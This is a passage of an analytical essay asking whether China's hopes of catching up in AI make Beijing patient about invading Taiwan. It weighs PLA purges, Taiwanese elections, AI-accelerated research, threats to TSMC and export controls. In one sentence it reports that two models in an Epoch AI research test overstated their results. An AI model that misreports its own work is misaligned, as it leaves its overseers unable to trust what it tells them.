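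China's economic problems make those costs harder to bear, which gives Beijing good reason to avoid a war that would bring heavy sanctions. The latest five-year plan warns of "risks and hidden dangers", which Glaser and Hsiao list as local government debt, deflation, the property crisis and slowing productivity growth.

The purges have also left the PLA less ready to fight. The military accomplished less in 2025 than it probably intended, according to people familiar with US thinking quoted in The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026).

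Beijing can also hope to achieve its aims through Taiwanese politics. The Kuomintang (KMT), Taiwan's main opposition party, favours closer ties with the mainland. It controls the legislature together with the smaller Taiwan People's Party, and the two have blocked a special defence budget of $40 billion there. In the summer of 2025, the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) supported an attempt to recall KMT legislators, but none were removed. The KMT's chair, Cheng Li-wun, openly embraces a Chinese identity, and Xi received her in Beijing in April 2026.

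Opinion polls are only somewhat encouraging for Beijing. Among Taiwanese in their twenties, support for independence fell from 26.7% in October 2023 to 17.9% in November 2025, while support for unification rose from 1.4% to 6.8%. These figures suggest that Beijing has reason to expect Taiwan not to declare independence, but they give little sign that Taiwan will choose unification. The Party can't give up its claim to Taiwan either, because it treats the issue as a matter of sovereignty and of its own legitimacy (Brookings, 2026).

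Doubts about American support can encourage either patience or an attack. After his visit to Beijing in May 2026, Trump said he didn't want Taiwan to "go independent" or American forces to "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war", as quoted in FPRI's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that policy had changed. Glaser and Hsiao think Beijing expects American commitments to keep weakening, which makes waiting attractive. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that China could see American indifference as a chance to invade in 2026, according to a summary in the Taipei Times. Beijing's choice depends partly on whether it expects a future president to be more willing to fight.

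Reuters reported on 1 October 2026 that US officials now consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. Its four sources (two current officials, one former official and another person) said this was mainly because the purges have delayed military readiness and Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. One official said China still lacked too much of what it would need for the hardest military operation since the Normandy landings. Nobody quoted in the report cited AI, but these few anonymous sources may not have listed every factor.

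That account is still more informative than the public intelligence assessment of March 2026, which concluded that China had no plan to invade in 2027. The unclassified version did not explain its reasoning, according to The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026). Some critics also thought the assessment too relaxed, and The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that it understates China's Taiwan strategy.

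### Before and after DeepSeek's R1

If AI explained much of Beijing's patience, we would expect Chinese leaders and scholars to have been less patient before January 2025, or to have started citing AI afterwards. There is little public evidence of either.

CSIS's *What is Beijing's Timeline for "Reunification" with Taiwan?* finds considerable continuity in authoritative Chinese texts from 1992 to 2022. Leaders linked unification to national rejuvenation, which they aim to achieve by 2049, and avoided any firm deadline before then. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, a Party resolution declared that "time and momentum are always on our side". Xi told Biden the same month that China was "patient", Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. Cho and Le Corre write in *How Does Beijing Read U.S. Power* that the related slogan that the East is rising and the West declining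 took hold after a declaration by Xi in 2018.

Beijing's hints of impatience are just as old. Jiang Zemin said in 2002 that the Taiwan question must not drag on indefinitely, and Xi said in 2013 and 2019 that it should not pass from one generation to the next. Western analysts were also arguing about Beijing's patience well before R1. *The Taiwan Temptation*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2021, argued that Beijing might resort to force. Andrew Nathan took the opposite view in 2022 in *Beijing Is Still Playing the Long Game on Taiwan*.

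The most direct comparison is between Liu Guoshen's views before and after R1. In May 2023, 20 months before R1, he said there was no need to exaggerate the urgency of the Taiwan issue and that Beijing should move at its "own rhythm", according to Wang's *'No need to exaggerate'*. In February 2026 he gave much the same advice, but with more emphasis on American decline.

| Evidence | Before January 2025 | After January 2025 | Explanations other than AI |
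|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statements | Time is on China's side, no firm deadline before 2049 | Xi is "fully confident" and gives no timetable | Long-standing policy |
| Liu Guoshen | No need to rush (2023) | Don't spend too much strength on Taiwan (2026) | American decline |
| Large exercises | Larger and more threatening | Smaller in 2025, somewhat larger in 2026 | Purges |
| Pressure close to Taiwan | Frequent flights across the strait's median line | Ships within 24 nautical miles, a drone over Taiwanese territory | Opposition to Lai, doubts about US resolve |

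Chinese specialists have had good opportunities to mention AI since R1. In April 2025, Yan Anlin, whom Beijing regularly consults on Taiwan, predicted that full unification would probably take another five to ten years (Yan 2025, *Beijing Adviser Yan Anlin on Why a Timetable for Taiwan Reunification Has Disadvantages*). He said the deciding factor was how far China's hard and soft power could grow, but AI does not appear in the published summary of his main points. He also described a "sense of urgency", so he wasn't simply endorsing waiting. The editors who republished the interview caution that he probably chose his words for their effect on foreign and Taiwanese readers.

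Zhou Bo of Tsinghua University wrote in June 2026 that the shifting balance of power would make it harder for Washington to sell arms to Taiwan. In the Tsinghua summary of his article, *Does Pete Hegseth's volte face on China reflect an America in decline* (2026), military AI appears only as a topic on which the US and Chinese militaries could agree on rules.

Xi was equally general when he met Cheng in April 2026. By her account, he said differences across the strait had deep roots and would take patience to resolve. Pekingnology's *Beijing Is Not Rushing Reunification* treats the meeting as a sign that Beijing feels strong enough to outlast Taiwan's independence movement. Xi would have had reason to sound patient anyway, since threats could have embarrassed the KMT.

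China's conduct changed more than its language. The smaller exercises of 2025 came after R1, but US officials attribute them to the purges. Other forms of pressure increased. Chinese ships entered the zone within 24 nautical miles of Taiwan in late 2025 and early 2026. In January 2026, a Chinese military drone violated Taiwan's territorial airspace for the first time, according to Brookings. TVBS News' *Taiwan expert highlights Beijing's deeper cross-strait focus* (2025) reports that Chang Wu-ueh of Tamkang University considers the changes in Beijing's Taiwan policy revolutionary and expects 2026 to 2030 to be crucial.

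A more confident China might well increase the pressure while putting off an invasion, so these events don't rule out a contribution from AI. But American politics explains them at least as well. In *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*, Messingschlager (2026) links the risk of Chinese probing to Washington's habit of treating its commitments to Taiwan as deals it can renegotiate.

The timing makes it almost impossible to isolate the effect of AI. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, and the trade war, the failed recall votes and the worst of the purges followed within about a year. The comparison can't rule out an effect from DeepSeek, but Beijing was publicly patient before it had an AI success to be confident about.

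### The debate over a "best window"

Some Chinese analysts have argued that now is the best time to take Taiwan by force. *Is Now the "Best Window" for Military Unification with Taiwan?*, an unsigned China Focus article, sets out their reasons and the objections. They argue that delay could make unification harder, because the DPP keeps winning presidential elections and a separate Taiwanese identity may be becoming permanent. They also argue that the United States is divided at home and occupied with wars in Europe and the Middle East, and that the PLA may already be strong enough near China's coast to deter American intervention.

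Opponents reply that these conditions are temporary, while the dangers of a landing remain. The purges have shaken the PLA's command, and a war would probably bring sanctions when China's economy is already weak. Japan has strengthened its southwestern islands, and the Philippines has given American forces more access to bases near Taiwan. Satellites and other sensors would make a surprise attack difficult.

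The two camps also disagree about the long run. Those who think time favours Beijing point to its shipyards and defence industry, and to its growing self-reliance in semiconductors, aircraft engines and core software. The other camp thinks time favours Taiwan and its partners, because it expects their defences to improve and their alliances to grow closer while China's population ages. Washington and its partners are also moving some chipmaking out of Taiwan, which might make it easier for them to impose sanctions on China because they would have less to lose from a disruption there.

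The article comes closest to linking AI with the timing of an attack in its discussion of technology, which gives Beijing little reason to wait. It calls chips and AI the core of the contest, but notes that China has to rebuild an entire supply chain largely on its own, while the United States can draw on several advanced economies. It concludes that time may favour the American side if technological dominance decides the rivalry. Chinese leaders who accepted this could see AI as a reason to attack sooner.

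No Chinese official or scholar is known to have argued publicly that Beijing should wait on Taiwan because Chinese AI is catching up. Such arguments may exist in Chinese-language journals or internal papers, and Beijing tightly controls public writing on Taiwan. But if AI were central to Beijing's timing, at least some of the many Chinese writers who discuss national strength would probably have hinted at it.

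Chinese opinion isn't uniformly patient either. Researchers interviewed policy elites in Beijing, Taipei and Washington for the book *The Myth of War in the Taiwan Strait*. The Toda Peace Institute's *Strategic Stability Without Illusions* reports that many on all three sides saw a possible window for conflict between 2027 and 2035, while about a quarter of the mainland Chinese interviewees rejected the idea that war is inevitable.

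The scholar Zheng Yongnian, quoted in Sinification's *Turning Crisis into Opportunity*, doubts that the United States could sustain a war over Taiwan, because the island is only one part of American strategy but a matter of sovereignty for China. Sinification's *Liberating Taiwan by Force According to Prof. Jin Canrong* reports that even Jin, a hawk known for predicting armed unification, implicitly called for patience after Taiwan elected Lai Ching-te president in January 2024, a year before DeepSeek released R1.

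### How much is left for AI

Beijing has five main reasons for restraint besides AI: the cost of war, the weak economy, the purges, hopes for the KMT, and the expectation that American support will erode. Suppose each independently has a 40% chance of being enough by itself to keep Beijing from attacking before 2028. The chance that at least one is enough is then 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, so confidence in AI could be decisive in at most the remaining 8% of cases.

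But the reasons overlap, because a weak economy raises the cost of a war. If they amount to only three independent reasons, the chance that none of them would stop an attack by itself rises to about 22%. If there is also a 40% chance that confidence in AI would be enough to stop an attack by itself, AI makes the difference in roughly 3% to 9% of cases. These inputs are guesses, but they illustrate why AI is unlikely to be the deciding factor when there are so many others.

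AI could still be one of several weak reasons that together give Beijing a strong reason to wait. Its largest effect is probably on Beijing's long-term optimism, which also draws on China's industrial strength and its success in the trade war. That optimism existed before DeepSeek and could outlast a setback in AI.

### The argument that China must hurry

McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Deterrence Gap*, a study for the US Army War College, argue that most of the things that once held China back have decayed. They identify four trends that make an invasion more likely:

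- The idea of "One China" is losing its value as a formula that lets Beijing, Taipei and Washington live with their disagreement.
- China's economic growth is slowing.
- China is being cut off from the global semiconductor supply chain, while the United States is moving chipmaking home.
- The military balance gives China a window of opportunity that is closing.

McKinney and Harris judge that China is likely to invade Taiwan within ten years. In the US military's terminology, "likely" means a probability of 51% to 80%, and they put their estimate near the top of that range with moderate confidence. They see the mid-to-late 2020s as a period of particularly high risk. In a survey they cite, 63% of experts considered an invasion in that ten-year period possible, but only 10% considered it likely.

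Peace since January 2024 is only weak evidence against high estimates of the risk of invasion. If the risk over ten years is 80% and constant, it is about 15% a year, and the chance of no invasion by December 2026 is 63%. If the ten-year risk is 20%, that chance is 94%. Nearly three years without an invasion therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.5 to 1.

Self-sufficiency in chips would also make a later war less damaging to China, which is a serious challenge to the idea that technological progress makes Beijing patient.

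The military part of the argument looks weaker than it did in 2024. McKinney and Harris wrote two years before the investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, and US officials now think the PLA is less ready than Xi had intended. But a delay doesn't necessarily make Taiwan safe. If the defenders were also improving, Xi might have to choose between attacking with an unready force and giving up the chance.

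A related argument is that China is close to the peak of its power. Michael Beckley and Hal Brands, its best-known advocates, make it in their 2022 book *Danger Zone*, which McKinney and Harris cite. They think a country is especially dangerous when it has risen quickly and then begins to expect decline, because its leaders fear losing the chance to achieve their ambitions. China has an ageing population, slower growth and heavy local debts. If Xi thinks China's relative power will soon fall, he should prefer a war in the 2020s to one in the 2030s.

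Official optimism doesn't rule out that Beijing's leaders fear decline, since they would be unlikely to admit it publicly. Their long-term chipmaking projects are better evidence against such a fear, though a government worried about decline might fund them too.

AI could affect this calculation through the economy. If China's workforce shrinks by 0.5% a year and output per worker grows by 2%, the economy grows by about 1.5% a year and doubles in about 47 years. If AI and robots raise productivity growth to 3%, it doubles in about 28 years. Leaders who believe in such gains have less reason to fear that China is peaking, even if its AI models stay months behind American ones. AI may be more likely to make Beijing patient by raising expectations of growth than by raising hopes of military superiority, though China's relative power would still depend on how much the United States also gained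 from AI.

### The 2028 elections

Taiwan will elect a president in January 2028. A KMT victory would give Beijing a friendlier government in Taipei, while President Lai's re-election would give the DPP a fourth consecutive term. Either result could change China's plans, regardless of how good its AI models are by then.

Local elections on 28 November 2026 improved the DPP's prospects. The party won about 48% of the vote to the KMT's 47% and now governs ten of Taiwan's 22 cities and counties, up from five. The KMT kept Taipei and New Taipei but lost Taichung, the second-largest city. In *Taiwan's Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), David Sacks expects Lai to stand again and thinks the KMT did well enough to prevent panic in Beijing. He adds that a confident Lai will have less need to stir up his supporters over China. RUSI's *Taiwan's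 Local Election is Bad News for Beijing* is bleaker for Beijing, suggesting that the DPP may be becoming Taiwan's default ruling party.

Beijing's hopes for the KMT also depend on politicians who may disappoint it. Cheng is the most unpopular major politician in Taiwan, and many of her party's candidates kept their distance from her during the campaign. To avoid splitting the opposition vote in 2028, the KMT will need a joint ticket with the Taiwan People's Party, which increased its council seats from 14 to 34 and can now ask for more in return.

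Demand for AI hardware is helping Lai politically. It is the main reason Taiwan's economy is on course to grow by more than 13% in 2026, its fastest rate in nearly half a century. RUSI points out that this growth makes it hard for opponents to claim that the DPP has sacrificed prosperity for ideology. The party even won Hsinchu county, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry. If the boom helps re-elect Lai, AI could reduce Beijing's patience by more than DeepSeek increased it.

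The two-date model can include Beijing's hope of winning without a war. Let *q* be the chance that Taiwan accepts unification peacefully before the later date. Waiting is then worth

d[qV + (1 − q)W]

where W is the expression in square brackets in the original formula for waiting. The table keeps the earlier illustrative numbers, with attacking now worth 10 and a 10% chance that the option to attack closes.

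| Chance of peaceful unification (*q*) | Value of waiting if AI doesn't help | Value of waiting if AI improves China's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.1 | 24.0 |
| 2% | 6.2 | 18.1 |
| 0% | 4.5 | 16.7 |

Even if Beijing expects nothing from AI, it prefers to wait when the chance of peaceful unification is above about 6.4%, so a 10% chance is enough. If an election cuts the chance to 2%, Beijing prefers waiting to attacking only if it expects AI to help. Confidence in AI could therefore become a more important reason for restraint after 2028, when Beijing may have fewer other reasons to wait. If an attack already looks likely to fail, Beijing would probably wait whatever it expects from AI.

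Analysts disagree about what Beijing would do if Lai won. One US official told Reuters that 2028 would become "pretty sporty", and the people Reuters interviewed thought China might increasingly consider force. Glaser and Hsiao think a military takeover would be unlikely unless Beijing concluded that Lai was moving towards formal independence, especially with American support. They expect sharper pressure first, such as ships and aircraft inside Taiwan's 12-nautical-mile limit, or a quarantine requiring vessels to get Chinese permission to dock.

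Two other political events could change Beijing's calculations. Xi is likely to secure another term at the Party congress in late 2027 and to appoint new members of the Central Military Commission. Glaser and Hsiao worry that commanders chosen for loyalty may not tell him how risky a war would be. In November 2028 Americans will elect a president who might support Taiwan more openly than Trump has. Three of the people who spoke to Reuters thought Beijing might want to see the result before deciding on military action. One official doubted that the election would be decisive, because Beijing considers Republicans and Democrats largely aligned on Taiwan.

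## What would make Beijing stop expecting to catch up

Beijing would have good reason to stop expecting to catch up if American developers used AI to speed up their own research and Chinese developers couldn't do the same. This speed-up seems to have begun at one American company, but it's much less clear that it will leave followers behind permanently. If Chinese leaders believed it would, they might see an attack on Taiwan as a way to cut off the chips American developers need. An attack could narrow the gap in computing power, but it would probably leave the United States ahead and China far worse off than if it hadn't attacked.

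### The same lag can mean a larger gap

Suppose the ability of the leading models doubles every *d* months, on some suitable measure, and a follower is *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If ability doubles every six months, a six-month lag means the leader's models are twice as capable. If it doubles every three months, the same lag means they are four times as capable.

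| Lag | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |

Effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of training methods, is one measure that can double like this. If it grows 13.8-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate, it doubles about every 3.2 months, and a six-month lag means a 3.7-fold gap. If it doubles twice as fast, the same lag means a 13.8-fold gap. A model with 14 times the effective compute can probably do some tasks that the weaker model can't do at all, though it isn't 14 times as useful.

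Much depends on whether Chinese progress speeds up when American progress does. Suppose American progress accelerates from one doubling every six months to one every three, while Chinese progress continues at one every six. China starts six months behind, a twofold gap. After a year it is nine months behind and the gap is eightfold, and after two years it is 15 months behind and the gap is 32-fold. For the first six months, however, the measured lag stays at six months, because Chinese models are still matching American ones from before the acceleration. Beijing could therefore be falling behind quickly without seeing any change in the measure it usually relies on.

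Measuring the gap in months can also make China's position look better than it is. If both countries double their pace and the gap in effective compute stays tenfold, the lag falls from about 10.5 months to 5.3. Chinese officials might then wrongly think their developers were catching up.

### Why China might not share the speed-up

Research takes labour and computing power, and AI can supply only the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the two are about equally important:

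speed of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, researchers need four times as much labour to find better methods twice as fast, and nine times as much to find them three times as fast. They also use up the easier ideas sooner, so they need more and more labour to maintain that pace. Cotra guesses that AI must now be multiplying the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten to explain the company's progress. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

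By the same formula, a Chinese developer with a tenth of an American company's computing power would find better methods at about 32% of the American speed, even with as much research labour. But AI systems that do research also need chips. If the Chinese developer could run only a tenth as much AI labour, and people contributed little, its speed would fall to 10%. Chinese developers have stayed much closer to American companies than this because they can copy, which the formula leaves out.

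AI labour is already expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. At that rate, one researcher would use $5.75 million worth over 250 working days, slightly more than DeepSeek said it spent on the final pretraining run for V3.

Chinese developers will have less to copy if American companies keep their best models for their own research. Suppose an American company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it. A Chinese developer six months behind the public models is then nine months behind the model the company is using to build its next one. If ability doubles every three months, the gap is eightfold instead of fourfold.

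There are already signs of this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from one jump with Mythos, and that the acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Mowshowitz also quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outside users have. A Chinese developer that obtained the same model still couldn't use it on that scale.

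### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR spent 11 weeks on the study and had data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

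The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. On the effective-compute figures above, a six-month lag would mean a gap of roughly fourfold at 1.1 times the old pace and 45-fold at 2.9 times. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not apply to messier work.

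Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Chinese researchers can therefore read that Anthropic has sped up, but they can't read much about how it did so.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models from July. METR agrees with Anthropic that those models posed low catastrophic risks, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

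OpenAI published two reports on its own researchers in 2026, both called *Research acceleration*. The September report says the company has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The November report estimates that agents working without help completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks OpenAI gave them in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing complex code for running models. OpenAI warned in September that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these figures.

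Inventing a new method is harder for AI than carrying out a defined task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could devise a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. That technique, self-distillation policy optimisation, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even though they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Both models also overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew about the technique did better but did not fully solve the task.

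Epoch AI's result is compatible with METR's, because inventing methods is only part of research. People can supply the ideas while AI writes the code, runs the experiments and watches for failures. If research works this way, a follower can still learn many of the ideas from papers and former employees, but it will need a lot of computing power to develop them as quickly as the leader.

An earlier acceleration didn't leave China behind. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. DeepSeek reproduced the basic approach within months. An acceleration that comes from a new method can spread the same way, but one that comes from running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers may not.

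Some forecasters expect the process to go much further soon. Six members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such AI researchers would rather lose all its human researchers than lose them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's results that AI has already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Such a large surprise is a reason to take the acceleration seriously, but also to doubt that anyone can predict how it will go over the next year.

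### Theft, plateaus and slow adoption

Even a large American lead might not last if China could steal advances it couldn't reproduce. Lifland and colleagues think China will probably be able to steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model's parameters too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites scholars who believe espionage could make any advantage short-lived. But one theft wouldn't be enough for China to keep up. If the ability of the best American model doubles every three months and China can't improve the model it stole, the stolen model will be a quarter as capable as the American one after six months. China would have to keep stealing, or have enough chips to make its own improvements.

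Leaks through staff and publications would help China too. American companies can limit leaks with more secrecy, but that also makes it harder for their own researchers to work together.

Progress could also slow down. One reason, which Cotra's model includes, is that each new improvement takes more work than the last. If American models reached a plateau, Chinese models could reach it some months later and close the gap. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, so it would be risky for Beijing to plan on a plateau soon.

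Slow adoption is a better reason for calm. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work. None met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that lead its capabilities index. Armed forces are also slow to field new AI, so an American company could pull far ahead in research well before US forces near Taiwan became much stronger. Beijing would have time to react, though some of its options are dangerous.

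### What might change minds in Beijing

Chinese experts don't expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage for now, according to most of the reports that Michael Mazarr of RAND has seen. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the other. He thinks leaders will notice this and be less tempted to use force, but says a single, unmistakable threshold could change their minds.

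News of AI improving AI has reached Chinese readers. In July 2026 the technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost) published a contributor's article on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, *GPT-5.6背后最恐怖的真相，AI已经开始自我进化了* ("The most frightening truth behind GPT-5.6: AI has begun to evolve by itself"). It points out that the largest model, Sol, trained the smallest, Luna. Four months later the Party journal *Qiushi* mentioned the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Neither article shows that the leadership expects to lose.

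Four developments seem most likely to change Beijing's expectations.

| Development | Why it could end the hope of catching up | What might still reassure Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese flagship models fall more than a year behind | Copying no longer keeps up | Rapid growth in Chinese chip production |
| American companies stop releasing their best models | Chinese developers can't distil them or measure the gap | Successful espionage |
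| US forces demonstrate a major new capability based on AI | The lead has become a military one | Countermeasures, nuclear weapons |
| Washington openly seeks permanent dominance | China expects the United States to use any lead against it | Believable limits on how Washington would use it |

The last of these depends more on politicians than on engineers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race, driven by the expectation that the winner will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is itself a serious danger to the United States. American officials who describe AI as a contest with one permanent winner may also convince Beijing that it is one, whether or not that is true.

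### The argument that TSMC could become a target

In August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, two Washington researchers explained how despair about AI could lead to an attack on Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, wrote in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security. They argue roughly as follows:

1. The American lead in AI is narrow and rests largely on better chips, nearly all of which TSMC makes in Taiwan.
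2. Export controls have cut China off from those chips, so it has less to lose if production stops.
3. Chinese leaders may come to believe that the United States is about to gain an advantage they can never overcome.
4. By taking Taiwan, Beijing could then hope to achieve unification and level the AI competition at the same time.

They also see a reason for Beijing to hurry. TSMC's overseas plants are unlikely to give the United States meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. Once the plants do, China will gain less by stopping production on the island. The years before 2030 also include the PLA's 2027 readiness goal, a Party congress, and presidential elections in both Taiwan and the United States.

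Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also suspect that restricting rare-earth exports will give Beijing less leverage over time, which might make it consider more drastic steps.

They have strong reservations about their own argument. They say twice that politics will matter more than AI in any decision about Taiwan. They also mention China's fragile economy and doubts about the PLA's readiness, and find it debatable whether Xi believes AGI is near. Beijing may be betting that AGI is overhyped, or that China can reach advanced AI by another route, such as systems modelled on the brain.

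Events since then have strengthened some of these reservations. The purges have set back the PLA, and Kimi K3 gave Beijing a reason to think it was keeping up. But METR's findings make the fear of an unbeatable lead more plausible than it was in 2025. The argument still lacks evidence that any Chinese leader has considered attacking Taiwan for this reason. It's useful mainly as a warning that the incentive could appear if Beijing lost hope of catching up.

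A war could also start by accident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. This could happen even if no leader wanted TSMC's factories destroyed, because leaders who think the stakes are higher could be less willing to back down.

### Would an attack help China?

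How much an attack would help Beijing depends on how far it would narrow the gap in computing power. The table projects both countries' totals two years ahead, starting from the earlier figures of 2.2 million Nvidia H100 equivalents in China and five times as many in the United States. In the peacetime projection, American computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. In the wartime projection, the United States gets no new chips, and China gets only what Huawei makes, at its estimated 2026 rate of 880,000 H100 equivalents a year.

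| Two years later | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, with recent Chinese growth (2.77-fold a year) | 69 million | 17 million | 4 |
| Peace, with growth at China's official target (1.4-fold a year) | 69 million | 4.3 million | 16 |
| War, with Huawei producing normally | 11 million | 4.0 million | 2.8 |
| War, with Huawei producing nothing | 11 million | 2.2 million | 5 |

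An attack could therefore narrow the gap considerably, especially if Beijing expected slow growth at home. This is the strongest reason to think TSMC could become a target. But even if Huawei's factories ran normally through a war with the United States, American developers would still have nearly three times as much computing power as Chinese ones. China would also have less than a quarter of the computing power it would have had in peace if recent growth had continued.

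The table leaves out losses on both sides. The United States would keep some production in Arizona, while China would lose access to the chips it rents abroad. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post by a writer who claims no special expertise on China, points out that Washington would almost certainly stop chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling. Washington might also bomb Chinese chip factories, especially if China had destroyed TSMC's. If each country disabled the factories the other relies on, America's larger stock of chips would become more valuable.

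Faster AI research is the development most likely to frighten Beijing, but it would also reduce what Beijing could gain by destroying chip factories. In the earlier estimate, computing power grew 4.6-fold a year and better methods contributed another threefold. A war that stopped all growth in computing power would lengthen the doubling time of effective compute from 3.2 months to 7.6 months. If AI made methods improve twice as fast, they would contribute ninefold a year, and effective compute would double every 3.8 months even without new chips. American researchers would probably progress more slowly than that, because they need more computing power for experiments as the easy ideas run out, but an attack would still set them back less than it would without AI's help.

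To help Beijing much, an attack would also have to come before American companies had installed the chips they need for automated research. At that stage, Beijing would know little about whether the research would succeed. By the time it had strong evidence, the chips would already be in American data centres, where a blockade of Taiwan could not affect them.

Capturing the factories would be better for China than destroying them, but one side would probably wreck them during the fighting. Much of TSMC's advantage comes from its engineers' knowledge, and they may not cooperate with an occupying government. The factories also need a steady supply of foreign machines and parts, which sanctions would interrupt.

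China might gain more by threatening the supply of chips than by ending it. The same post suggests that Beijing could blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands, then demand looser export controls or even access to TSMC's and ASML's technology in return for peace. An American government that didn't think AGI was near might not consider this a major concession. A blockade would still risk escalation, but Beijing could stop it if it was doing China too much harm.

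An attack makes little sense as a way to win the AI competition but more sense as a way to avoid losing badly, which is how a desperate government might see it. Beijing could also attack for other reasons and count damage to American AI as a bonus.

### The dilemma over export controls

If Beijing is holding off on war partly because it hopes to catch up in AI, the American policies that keep China behind could make war more likely. But policies that preserve that hope could give the PLA better AI for a later war.

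The best argument for tighter controls starts with how much chips could speed up automated research. In Cotra's model, a developer that relied entirely on AI researchers could double both its labour and its experiments by doubling its chips, and so find better methods twice as fast. Selling chips to China would then amount to selling it researchers, some of whom could work on weapons and cyberattacks. PLA units have already tried to obtain banned Nvidia chips. CNAS recommends making sure that American resources and technology don't aid China's AI development. Tighter controls may also do little to weaken Beijing's restraint, since it was patient about Taiwan before it had any success in AI to give it hope, and it has several stronger reasons not to attack. A longer American lead would give Taiwan and the United States more time to improve their defences.

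Supporters of looser controls can reply that the danger lies in rare but terrible cases. Beijing's other reasons for patience could weaken after 2028, just when automated research might make the American lead look permanent. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't call for lifting the controls, but they list continued restrictions among the things that could force China's leaders to reassess. If China bought chips from Taiwan, it would have more to lose from a war, and its developers would have less reason to switch to Huawei. Washington could also stop the sales if China became more threatening, but it can't cut off chips China makes for itself. On this view, keeping Beijing willing to wait is worth a somewhat stronger PLA.

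In the two-date model, tighter controls are dangerous mainly if Beijing already thinks an attack is worthwhile. American officials think China still lacks much of what it needs for an invasion, so tighter controls are probably less dangerous in 2026 than they would be once the PLA was ready. That favours tighter controls for now, provided Washington also helps Taiwan defend itself.

Looser export controls may do little to strengthen either the PLA or Beijing's interest in peace, because China may refuse to buy the chips. After Washington allowed some H200 sales in January 2026, Beijing held up the purchases.

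Washington also has ways to reduce the danger without changing how many chips it sells:

- Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would have the United States show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities, so that it doesn't appear to want to subjugate others.
- Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow progress towards AGI.
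- Washington could also support more chipmaking and packaging outside Taiwan.

Promises are the weakest of these, as Mazarr admits, because the two governments trust each other little. A new president could also break earlier promises. Spare factories and dispersed data centres take years to build, but they reduce what China could gain from an attack, whatever its leaders believe about American intentions.

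### Washington could be tempted to act first

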